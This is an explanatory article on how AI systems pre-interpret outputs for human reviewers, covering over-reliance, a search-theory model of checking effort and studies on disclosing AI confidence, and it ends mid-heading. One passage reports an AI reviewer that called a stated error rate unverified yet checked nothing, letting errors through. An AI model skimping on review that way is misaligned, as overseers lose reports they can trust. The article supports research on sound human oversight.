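# How Much an AI System Should Pre-Interpret Its Outputs for Human Reviewers

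## What pre-interpretation is and how its effects are measured

Pre-interpretation is anything an AI system adds to its output, selects from it or removes from it before a human reviewer sees it, so that the reviewer has less to work out. Reviewers rarely see the output alone. The system may add links, quotations, a summary or its own assessment, and it may hide some outputs entirely. The reviewer then accepts, corrects or rejects the output before anyone acts on it. For example, radiologists review marks that software places on scans, programmers review generated code, and paid raters check whether a chatbot's statements are true.

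Pre-interpretation can save reviewers time, which is limited, because much of their work is searching and reading that a machine can do. But a reviewer who receives a finished conclusion may stop looking for the facts that would overturn it. The same display can have both effects, so a study's verdict on it can depend heavily on which effect the study measures.

### The forms of pre-interpretation

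Suppose a chatbot has written "Strawberries are a good source of vitamin C" and a reviewer must pass or reject the sentence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, includes a full display for a very similar sentence, and most of the table below follows that display.

| Form | What the reviewer sees | Work it takes away |
|---|---|---|
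| Bare output | The sentence | None |
| Links | The sentence and the addresses of two web pages | Finding sources |
| Evidence | Quotations: 58.8 mg of vitamin C per 100 g of strawberries; adults need 40 mg a day | Finding the passage within the source |
| Flag | The sentence with "good source" highlighted | Working out which words need checking |
| Summary | "Sources put the vitamin C in 100 g of strawberries above an adult's daily need" | Reading the passages and putting them together |
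| Explanation | "The sentence is right, because 58.8 mg is more than 40 mg" | Connecting the facts to the claim |
| Verdict | "Accurate", confidence 95% | Reaching a conclusion |
| No display | Nothing, because the system has passed the sentence itself | The whole review |

Summarizing quotations can lose more information than it appears to. Jain and colleagues' display contains a third quotation, from an article on berries, which gives the vitamin C content of fresh strawberries as 5 to 50 mg per 100 g and describes it as highly variable. The summary uses the 58.8 mg figure and omits the range. At the bottom of that range, 100 g of strawberries would supply an eighth of an adult's daily requirement, and a careful reviewer might then hesitate to call them a "good source". A reviewer can notice this by reading the quotations but would have no reason to suspect it from the summary alone.

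To calculate the confidence figure, Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checking model 50 times on each sentence, threw out the runs that failed a format check, and took the most common verdict. The confidence is the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict, so a figure of 95% measures how consistent the model is with itself. A reviewer can use it to judge the sentence only if it is calibrated, meaning that verdicts given at 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. The figures in this study were roughly calibrated.

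Withholding an output from reviewers is the most complete form of pre-interpretation, and it is easy to overlook because nothing appears on the screen. Jain and colleagues used confidence-based routing, which accepted the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 0.62 and sent the other sentences to people. This left people with 280 of the 1,918 sentences to rate. The AI was right on 87.7% of the full set but on only 60.5% of those 280, so by subtraction about 125 of its wrong verdicts were among the 1,638 sentences that no person would have looked at.

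### Four stages of automation

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A machine can do none, some or all of the work at each stage. Links and quotations belong to the first stage, summaries and explanations to the second, and verdicts to the third. A system that passes a sentence without showing it to the reviewer reaches the fourth. The degree of automation rises as a machine reaches later stages or does more of the work within one. Simulator experiments have compared low degrees of automation with high ones.

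The stages don't always follow the order of the list. A flag directs the reviewer's attention, as first-stage help does, but a system can highlight "good source" only after it has scored those words as more doubtful than the rest. The reviewer may also assume that the unmarked words have been cleared. Selecting quotations also requires the system to make judgments first. The fact-checker in the DeepMind study kept only the search snippets it rated most relevant, and one of its queries, "strawberries good source of vitamin C", was more likely to bring up pages that agree with the claim than pages that don't.

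Explanations can include verdicts, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. In the human experiments of *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), participants checked claims using either retrieved passages or an explanation written by ChatGPT that included its prediction of whether the claim was true. The passages came with no prediction, so any difference between the two groups could come from the explanation's argument, its verdict, or both. The DeepMind display has a milder version of this problem, since the text headed "Summary of Evidence" ends by concluding that strawberries count as a good source.

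Jamieson and Skraaning have a more basic doubt about such schemes. In a reply to the researcher Kaber, they agree with him that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators of complex systems behave, and that the models' predictions often don't match what observers see in real settings. The four stages are still a convenient way to describe a display, but determining whether a given display helps its reviewers requires measurement.

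### The system itself or a second system

The same summary or verdict can come from the system that wrote the output or from another one. A chatbot that ends its answer by saying it has checked the facts is interpreting its own work. Jain and colleagues used a separate but related checker, fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to check sentences from Google's chatbot.

Whatever leads a system into an error may also lead it to defend that error when it interprets its own output. The evidence is mixed. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking mathematical answers, had models judge their own answers and one another's. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own answers than in the other models'. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's answers, so part of the reason may be that errors in those answers are harder to catch, whoever is checking. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three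 checkers, could not identify the stronger models' errors.

A second system, then, has to be capable enough to improve the review. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared ten review arrangements by F1, a score that combines the share of real errors a reviewer finds with the share of its reports that are correct. The top three arrangements all used a second model, and the best scored 32.3%, compared with 27.1% for ordinary self-review. A lightweight second model scored 27.0% in one set-up and 24.0% in another, so independence alone did not improve the score. However, the difference between the stronger and weaker second models was not statistically significant.

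Self-checks can still be useful for some purposes. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that asking a model to verify its own answer made several models' scores substantially better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. On a test of truthfulness, the benefit varied by model and, for some, with the wording of the prompt. The paper suggests, as an interpretation only, that a model may detect that its reasoning is shaky but miss that a fluent answer is false. In some settings, the ranking improved while the calibration got worse. Such a score could therefore be good enough to decide which cases people see but misleading as a percentage printed beside a verdict.

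### Time and workload

Review time is easy to record but can be misleading. In Jain and colleagues' first experiment, raters without assistance completed 25.2 ratings an hour. In the second wave, the average fell to 14.2. The drop can't simply be attributed to the displays, because one of the ten groups in that wave had no display, and all ten worked only on sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.75 or lower. Review times should be compared on the same cases. Even then, a faster review may be more efficient or more careless, and it is impossible to tell which from the time alone.

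Workload is how demanding the reviewer finds the task. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* drew on ratings of ten workload-related factors from 16 experiments, ranging from simple control tasks to aircraft simulation. According to NASA, the finished version has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, performance, effort and frustration. The overall score is a weighted average of the six.

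NASA calls the NASA-TLX the gold standard for measuring subjective workload. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, review theoretical and methodological problems with measuring mental workload in research on human-computer interaction. The questionnaire's performance scale poses a problem for review work because it records people's own opinions of how well they did. A reviewer reassured by a wrong verdict may think the job went very well. Studies therefore need a separate count of missed errors to tell whether a lower workload score is an improvement.

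### Trust and reliance

People often use "trust" and "reliance" interchangeably, but the research depends on distinguishing them. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and says that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". In studies of review, trust is mostly the reviewer's belief about how reliable the system is, so researchers ask about it. They measure reliance by observing what the reviewer does. Trust and reliance don't always go together. An operator may trust a machine but lack the time to engage it, and a reviewer with a long queue may follow a system that they don't much trust.

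Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, so that the reviewer does worse on those cases than without help. Under-reliance is not following it when it is right. Lee and See give examples of both from older machines. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. One source of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for information.

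*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures of reliance. The switch fraction is how often people switch from their first answer to the AI's, and the weight of advice is how far they move towards the AI's answer on a continuous scale. Neither measure depends on whether the advice was good. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same objection to counting how often people agree with the AI.

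A finer method records the person's decision before the advice and again after it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the outcomes that count when the two disagree. If the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, the person can hold firm or give way. If the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, the person can accept the correction or refuse it. These yield two ratios:

- Relative self-reliance = times the person held firm ÷ all cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong.
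- Relative AI reliance = times the person accepted the correction ÷ all cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right.

In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants made a decision before seeing the advice. Jain and colleagues note from earlier research that committing to a decision first can reduce over-reliance, so this design can change the reliance it is meant to measure. It also differs from most review at work, where reviewers receive the interpretation together with the output. In addition, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, which limits what they can show about professional reviewers.

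Jain and colleagues instead compared separate groups, one without assistance and the others each with a different display. The unassisted group is essential because some sentences are hard for everyone. Raters who never saw the AI's verdict were right only 61.5% of the time on sentences where it was wrong, compared with 71.3% where it was right. Without this group, researchers could mistake the entire 38.5% error rate on the first set of sentences for over-reliance.

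### Why average accuracy can mislead

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection problem, in which checking output is like trying to detect a faint signal. A reviewer scores a hit by rejecting a false sentence, a miss by accepting one, and a false alarm by rejecting a true one. An error that the reviewer misses is called an escaped error. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same theory to advice. It distinguishes between how well a person can tell right advice from wrong and how inclined they are to accept advice whatever its quality. When the AI is more accurate than the person, being more inclined to accept its advice raises the person's accuracy, even if they are no better at telling right advice from wrong.

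For example, an AI system might write 100 sentences, 80 of them true and 20 false, and attach an explanation and the verdict "accurate" to each one.

| Who decides | True sentences passed (of 80) | False sentences rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer with the bare sentences | 64 | 12 | 76 |
| Reviewer with explanation and verdict | 74 | 2 | 76 |
| AI alone, passing everything | 80 | 0 | 80 |

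Average accuracy is 76% with or without the display. With it, false alarms fall from 16 to 6, but escaped errors rise from 8 to 18. The assisted reviewer rejects 10% of the false sentences and 7.5% of the true ones, and so can now hardly tell them apart.

Average accuracy makes the display look even better as the AI improves. If 95 of the 100 sentences are true and the reviewer's rates stay the same, accuracy is 79% without the display and about 88% with it, even though the assisted reviewer still catches only one false sentence in ten.

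The last row of the table concerns complementarity, which means that people and AI together are more accurate than either alone. Neither reviewer in the example achieves it, because neither beats the 80% they would have scored by passing everything unread. Jain and colleagues achieved it with confidence-based routing, which was right on 89.3% of their sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for a majority vote of unassisted raters. Complementarity is a demanding standard, but it is based on average accuracy, so a team can meet it and still let through the few errors that matter most.

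The pattern in the table also appears in real data, though less extremely. Jain and colleagues studied the 280 sentences where their AI was least confident. Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and judgments were right 86% of the time when its overall verdict was right, well above the unassisted rate of 71.3%. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters with no help. Over all 280 sentences, the display did not significantly improve accuracy.

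Splitting the cases by whether the verdict was right is imprecise, because a wrong verdict can come with sound quotations that a reviewer may use to reach the right answer, and a right verdict can come with a faulty explanation. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that checking every intermediate step would measure over-reliance more accurately than their method did.

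## Models of how much checking a reviewer should do

A display can shorten a review by making errors quicker to find, or by making the reviewer believe there are fewer errors to find. A mathematical model of checking can separate the two effects. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, includes such a model, which treats checking as a search for an error that may not be there.

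### Checking as a search

The model uses five quantities:

- q is the share of outputs that contain an error before review.
- V is the number of minutes the reviewer spends checking one output.
- κ (kappa) is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error when there is one.
- R is the number of minutes it takes to repair an error that the reviewer finds.
- c is the number of minutes an escaped error costs later, whoever has to spend them. It is larger than R.

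If an output contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − exp(−V/κ)

If κ is 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in the first five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. The reviewer finds fewer errors in each extra minute than in the one before, so at some point they should stop.

To find that point, compare the cost of one more minute with what it is likely to save. After V minutes, the chance that an output still has an unfound error is q × exp(−V/κ). Another minute finds such an error with a probability of about 1/κ, and finding it saves c − R minutes. The extra minute therefore pays for itself until the share of outputs with an unfound error has fallen to

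q† = κ/(c − R)

Getting down to that share takes

V* = κ ln(q/q†)

minutes, where ln is the natural logarithm. If q is already at or below q†, the best check is no check.

The mathematics comes from search theory, which the American mathematician Bernard Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy and developed in later papers. Koopman worked out how to divide a limited amount of searching among several places where a target might be. Under the same detection formula, searchers should skip the places where the target is very unlikely to be, and search the others until each is equally likely to still contain it. Lijo's model is the version with only one place.

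As long as q is above q†, the share of errors that escape is always q†, so a better AI system shortens the review but doesn't reduce the share of errors that escape. A tenfold fall in q removes about 2.3κ minutes of checking. For given values of R and c, the only way to let fewer errors through is to lower κ, which good pre-interpretation should do.

### Easier checking compared with misplaced trust

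Suppose that κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes, an escaped error wastes 600 minutes and 10% of outputs contain an error. Then q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%, and the best check lasts 5 × ln(0.10/0.0085), or about 12.3 minutes.

Suppose one display quotes the relevant source passage beside each claim, which cuts κ to 2 minutes. Another leaves κ at 5 minutes but, perhaps by giving a confident verdict, leads the reviewer to believe that only 1% of outputs contain errors. The last column of the table is the sum of checking, repairs and the later cost of escaped errors.

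| Display | Checking time per output | Outputs that keep an error | Total cost per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% | 18.3 minutes |
| Makes errors quicker to find (κ = 2) | 6.8 minutes | 0.34% | 9.8 minutes |
| Makes errors seem ten times rarer | 0.8 minutes | 8.5% | 51.8 minutes |

Both displays shorten the review, and the misleading one saves about twice as much time. But when the time spent dealing with escaped errors is included, the misleading display takes 33.5 minutes more per output than no display. In Lijo's general formula for this loss, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m loses κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per output, provided they still do some checking. Overestimating the error rate wastes much less time, only 7 minutes in this example for a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are.

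Easier checking can also make a review longer. If only 1% of outputs contain errors, the best check at κ = 5 lasts 0.8 minutes, because there is little to gain from looking. At κ = 2 it lasts 2.2 minutes, and escaped errors fall from 0.85% to 0.34% of outputs. It would therefore be a mistake for a study to count the extra time as a failure of the display.

The same threshold applies to outputs that a system hides from reviewers. Skipping review makes sense only if the error rate among the hidden outputs is below q†, and someone has to check a sample to find out. Lijo calculates that showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.85% requires auditing 352 outputs and finding no errors. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, about 7.6% of the sentences that no person would have seen had wrong verdicts. With κ at 5 minutes, leaving those sentences unread would be worthwhile only if a wrong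 verdict took at most about an hour longer to fix later than during review.

### Where the formulas fail

The formulas assume that each output has at most one error that matters, that repairs don't introduce new errors, and that the reviewer never mistakes a sound output for a faulty one. They also assume that the reviewer decides on V in advance, keeps reading for that long even after finding an error, and chooses V to minimise everyone's expected minutes, including those that other people will spend on escaped errors.

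That last assumption is probably the least realistic for paid review. If the reviewer in the example cared about only 60 of the 600 minutes lost to an escaped error, their personal threshold would be 5/50, or 10%. That equals the error rate, so they would not check, even with an accurate view of the AI system. A hasty review may therefore have a cause other than over-trust.

Lijo also tried detection curves in which the chance of finding an error rises or falls as the search goes on. With these curves, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the escape rate was no longer constant. But in all 12 comparisons, over-trusting reviewers were at least as fast as well-informed ones and no more accurate, and in 11 they were both faster and less accurate. Stopping at the first error changes the results only slightly, with 0.84% of outputs keeping an error when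 q is 2% and 0.60% when q is 30%.

The model is also limited by having a single κ, because a display such as a summary can make some errors easier to find and others harder. The strawberry summary, for example, made the main comparison easy to check but left out the range that cast doubt on it.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents the closest related model, in which a worker chooses between doing the task by hand, delegating it without checking, and delegating it with checking. Some workers would rather do the task by hand than accept unchecked output, but would delegate it if they could check the result.

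### How flags should divide a reviewer's time

Flags raise a different problem, because they direct the reviewer's attention to some outputs and so away from the rest. Signal detection theory describes a flagger by its hit rate and its false-alarm rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, and a flagger catches 80% of the faulty ones and also flags 10% of the sound ones. It flags 40 faulty outputs and 95 sound ones, 135 in all. The 865 unflagged outputs include the other 10 faulty ones.

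The search model can be used to work out how long to spend on each group. With the same costs as before and κ at 5 minutes, the results are:

| What the reviewer reads | Minutes per output | Total checking time | Faulty outputs that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, ignoring the flags | 8.9 | 148 hours | 8.5 |
| Only the flagged outputs | 17.8 | 40 hours | 11.1 |
| Everything, with less attention to the unflagged | 17.8 flagged, 1.6 unflagged | 62 hours | 8.5 |

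Reading everything but spending less time on the unflagged outputs lets through no more errors than ignoring the flags, and takes less than half the time. Reading only the flagged outputs saves another 22 hours but lets through 2.7 more errors, which take 27 hours to deal with. Nearly all the errors missed this way are in outputs the reviewer never read.

The gap between the two strategies is small, and it depends on facts that reviewers can't learn from the flags. The unflagged outputs would no longer be worth reading if the flagger caught more than about 85% of errors with the same false alarms, or if the errors it missed were subtle ones that took people an average of seven minutes to find instead of five. To divide their time well, reviewers need to know how many errors the flagger misses, and someone can learn that only by checking unflagged outputs.

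### A test with AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of the model's predictions on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, rather than on people. The reviewer checked short briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings, and in some briefs Lijo had made one figure wrong. To check a figure, the reviewer had to use a tool that showed one line of a company's accounts at a time. According to the prompt, each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error wasted 10 hours. Checking all nine lines was therefore worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

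In one experiment, 30% of the briefs contained an error. When the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewer let no errors through. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups per brief on average, and 22.5% of the briefs still had a wrong figure after review. Based on the times set in the prompt, this saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes later.

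The reviewer's mistakes all came from not looking up the relevant lines. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the figure. Lijo warned the reviewer to treat the 3% figure as unverified, but this didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

The results did not match the formula for V*, under which checking should increase gradually as errors become more common. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate and varied it, the reviewer looked up either nothing or all nine lines in 96% of reviews. Checking all nine lines caught every error because it left nothing unchecked. The prompt also stated the costs, so the experiment mostly measured whether an AI system would act on the numbers it received, which people usually have to guess.

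### Checking costs and stakes for human reviewers

Experiments with people can raise and lower κ and c, though they can't set either exactly. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) did this with mazes in five studies involving 731 online participants. Participants had to say which of a maze's four possible exits was the real one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and, in most of the studies, was right 80% of the time. As an explanation, some participants also saw the AI's route to the exit, which passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

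The researchers varied the effort of checking in two ways, by changing the size of the maze and the form of the explanation. On 50 × 50 mazes, which are slow to solve by hand, highlighting the route reduced how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 mazes, it made no clear difference. Written directions ("left, up, right, up...") contain the same information as a highlighted route, but the reader has to trace them through the maze. People given written directions accepted more wrong suggestions than people shown a highlighted route, and did no better than people given no explanation.

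Nobody accepted a wrong suggestion when the route turned blue after crossing a wall, which made the error obvious, but only 15 people saw that version.

To vary the stakes, the researchers paid 114 participants either $0.01 or $0.50 for each correct answer on the hard mazes. The larger bonus reduced over-reliance, which is consistent with the search model because a participant loses more money by making a mistake.

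The last study measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for solving it with an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

These results come from very favourable conditions, because a highlighted route proves that an exit is right and a wrong route always has a visible flaw. Few explanations at work can be checked so conclusively. Vasconcelos and colleagues had previously tried a similar experiment with questions about Wikipedia passages, highlighting the answer in the text, but stopped early because there didn't seem to be a large effect. They think the task was too easy, since many participants said they had just skimmed the five paragraphs.

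Higher stakes may also improve only some parts of a reviewer's judgment. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that paying people for accuracy made their answers correct more often, both with and without AI advice, but did not significantly increase how often they said "I don't know". Without advice, people gave that answer 17% of the time when they weren't paid for accuracy and 21% when they were. With advice, they almost never gave it in either case. This matters for review because a reviewer who is never unsure won't ask a colleague for a second opinion.

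### Explanations that can be checked

The maze results fit a broader argument in Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the AI's answer. In their view, even an accurate description of how the AI reached its answer is not enough.

Two of their examples use the same kind of highlighting. If the question is where Einstein was born, and a trusted source contains the highlighted words "born in Ulm", the reader can confirm the answer at once. If the question is whether a film review is positive, an AI may highlight praise for the special effects and answer "positive", although the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighted words are positive, but the reader has to read the whole review to discover the mistake.

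An explanation of how to solve a maze may verify only one kind of answer. A valid route proves that there is a way out, but if the route shown goes through a wall, a valid one may still exist. If the question were which of three exits is nearest, the route to one exit would not be enough to answer it. Fok and Weld conjecture that people would need to see the shortest routes to all three.

Fok and Weld support the argument with 29 results from earlier experiments. All five results where they judged that the explanation allowed verification showed complementarity. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, showing the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation had the same benefit. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already known, so hindsight may have influenced their judgments, especially since they describe verifiability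 as a matter of degree.

The argument is a reason to prefer evidence to explanations, as those terms are used here. But a quotation helps only if the reviewer trusts the source, knows enough to interpret it and can tell whether the system has left out something important.

### Making people think before they see the advice

A system can make checking harder to avoid instead of making it easier. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 online participants. Each participant saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements.

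Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of them also saw its confidence when it was uncertain. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. They had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient to replace.

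| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Designs that make people think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The designs reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people using them were still much less accurate than people with no AI. Average accuracy hardly changed, which suggests the designs made people less accurate when the AI was right. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer committing to a choice over waiting.

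Users also rated the designs more complex than immediate advice (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale), though they didn't find the task itself significantly more difficult. Across all the designs, when the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the systems they liked and trusted least. An organisation that chose review software based on its reviewers' preferences could therefore end up with software that makes errors harder to catch.

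Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy demanding thinking with people who don't. When the AI was wrong, both groups got better at identifying the ingredient. But only those who enjoy demanding thinking got significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement, and they still succeeded only 11% of the time.

### How review time limits the speed-up from AI

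The whole job can't take less time than the review, however fast the AI system works. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a set of professional tasks that OpenAI uses to evaluate AI systems. On 220 of these tasks, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work themselves and 109 minutes to review an AI system's attempt.

GPT-5, a 2025 model, produced its attempts 90 times faster than the experts, but experts preferred its work to a human expert's only 39% of the time. If an expert reviews one attempt and redoes the whole task whenever the attempt is not preferred, the job is 1.12 times faster than working without AI. If the expert keeps asking for new attempts instead, the job is 1.39 times faster. With the older GPT-4o, whose work experts preferred 12.5% of the time, trying the AI once makes the job slower.

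Lijo points out that many rejected attempts might need only a small repair. Even if repairs took no time, GPT-5's speed-up would be at most 3.56, because reviewing each attempt would still take 109 minutes. The exact limit is uncertain because Patwardhan and colleagues took their review times from experts who were grading work for the study. They also left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes and assumed that reviewers catch every unsatisfactory attempt.

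The same figures can also show how much time would be saved if better pre-interpretation halved review time without letting more errors through. At GPT-5's 39% success rate, with a person redoing every failed task in full, the speed-up from one attempt would rise only from 1.12 to 1.32, because most of the time goes on redoing the work. If every attempt were good enough to accept, it would rise from 3.6 to 6.8. Quicker review therefore helps more as AI systems improve, so long as their outputs still need checking.

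## How much of the AI's own assessment to disclose

Many AI systems can attach a probability to an output, such as an 81% chance that a statement is true. The designer of a review system can show reviewers that figure, replace it with a rougher signal such as "likely true", or withhold it. The designer can also let the AI decide some cases alone. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) develops a method for choosing among these policies and tests it on fact-checking.

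### Predicting accuracy from the stated probability

The method applies to yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a statement is true. The AI gives each statement a calibrated probability x of being true. V(x) is the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing x. An AI deciding alone would call a statement true if x is above 0.5 and false if it is below, so its chance of being right is max(x, 1 − x).

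To estimate V, researchers show people the exact probabilities and record how often people are right at each value. The researchers can then predict how accurate people would be under other disclosure policies without testing each one, because a rougher signal has the same effect as showing the average probability of the cases it covers.

For example, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that people were right 64% of the time at x = 0.57 and 79% at x = 0.81. If a batch contains equal numbers of both kinds of statement, people who see each statement's exact x will be right 71.5% of the time. If the system shows only the average x, 0.69, they will be right about 69% of the time.

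Full disclosure does better here because V is convex, meaning its graph curves upwards like a bowl, so a straight line between two points on the graph lies above the curve. The height of the line is people's accuracy when they see the separate figures, and the height of the curve is their accuracy when they see only the average. If V is not convex, part of the curve lies above such a line, and hiding the differences between those cases makes people more accurate.

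Disclosing the AI's chance of error on each verdict can let more errors through if reviewers stop checking once the AI seems reliable enough. Suppose a reviewer always finds the right answer by checking, but checks only when the AI has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. Half of the AI's verdicts have a 20% chance of being wrong, and the other half have a 4% chance. If the reviewer sees the figure for each verdict, they check only the riskier half, and 2% of all verdicts are still wrong after review. If they see only the 12% average, they check everything and correct every error.

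Over 100 verdicts, however, the vaguer display adds 50 checks and prevents two errors. A reviewer who checks only when the risk of error is above 10% is treating one error as being as bad as ten checks, so 50 checks are as bad as five errors. Hiding the figures therefore makes sense only if an error is more than 2.5 times as bad for the organisation as it is for the reviewer.

V can also bulge if people underuse the AI's strongest assessments. In that case, grouping the high probabilities together and the low ones together may improve decisions.

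Comparing V(x), the accuracy of people who see the AI's figure x, with max(x, 1 − x), the accuracy of the AI alone, shows which cases to automate. At x = 0.81, people are right 79% of the time and the AI alone would be right 81% of the time. At x = 0.57, people are right 64% of the time and the AI 57%, so a person should decide. Someone who perfectly combined their own information with the AI's would never do worse than the AI, because they could always follow it.

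The main assumption is that a person's accuracy depends only on x, the average probability the system discloses. Someone who learns that the AI's probability is 0.7 must then be as accurate as someone who learns that it is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. This can fail when the person and the AI share information. In the extreme case, a person who already has all the AI's information gains nothing from learning the average, so their accuracy depends on the AI's probability before the system averaged it.

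### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 people from the online research panel Prolific to judge 30 statements each. The statements came from a database of claims about the contents of Wikipedia, and 65% were true. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers converted its scores into calibrated probabilities. Participants saw the AI's probability and a link to a Google search, and could consult other sources. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They also learned the right answer after every statement, which rarely happens in review work.

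People were right 73.5% of the time and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, but their strengths differed. When the AI's probability, x, was 0.5, its verdict was no better than chance, but people were right 62% of the time. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people would have done better by following the AI. V was approximately convex, so the method recommended automating those cases and showing people the exact probability for the rest.

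People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. This seems to have done little harm. In a later comparison with people who saw no individual probabilities, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that showing the AI's probabilities made people's own information only 0.1 percentage points less accurate overall, though the loss was 2.7 points on statements that the AI gave less than a 25% chance of being true.

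People's overconfidence in their own information was a bigger problem. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people gave to the AI would raise it by only 0.1. An earlier experiment by an overlapping team found instead that radiologists gave the AI too little weight.

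### Results of the five policies

In September 2024, 2,000 new participants tested five policies, judging eight statements under each. The table also includes the AI alone for comparison. The times are averages over all statements, counting those the AI decides as zero seconds.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's probabilities | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48.3 seconds |
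| People decide everything and see one of three signals ("stoplight") | 73.2% | 72.5% | 44.6 seconds |
| People decide everything and see exact probabilities | 73.5% | 72.3% | 44.6 seconds |
| AI decides the clearer cases; people decide the rest without individual probabilities | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16.0 seconds |
| AI decides the clearer cases; people decide the rest and see exact probabilities | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20.0 seconds |
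| AI decides everything | Not applicable | 73.3% | None |

When people decided everything, seeing the exact probabilities raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points. The three-signal "stoplight" policy worked just as well. Participants saw one of three average probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) rather than colours or words, so the experiment did not test whether labels such as "likely true" would work equally well.

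Once the AI decided the clearer cases, showing people its probabilities for the rest added only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. V is almost flat across the uncertain cases, so a person does about equally well whether the AI's figure is 45% or 60%. Most of the benefit came from choosing which cases people should judge.

The most accurate policy beat the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points. Since people spent an average of 20 seconds per statement, each additional correct answer took about 21 minutes of human work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious an error would be. This policy also leaves many errors unseen, because roughly 15% of the AI's verdicts on the automated statements were wrong. People would have made slightly more errors on those statements, even if they had seen the AI's probabilities.

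Every prediction was within 1.6 points of the measured result. The largest error was for people without the AI's probabilities, who did better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because cases where the AI is confident are also slightly easier for people. This violates the assumption that only x matters, but not by enough to change the ranking of the main policies.

A designer could also exaggerate the AI's probabilities to make up for people's reluctance to follow them. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that the benefit may wear off as people learn that the figures aren't calibrated.

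### What changes with a stronger AI

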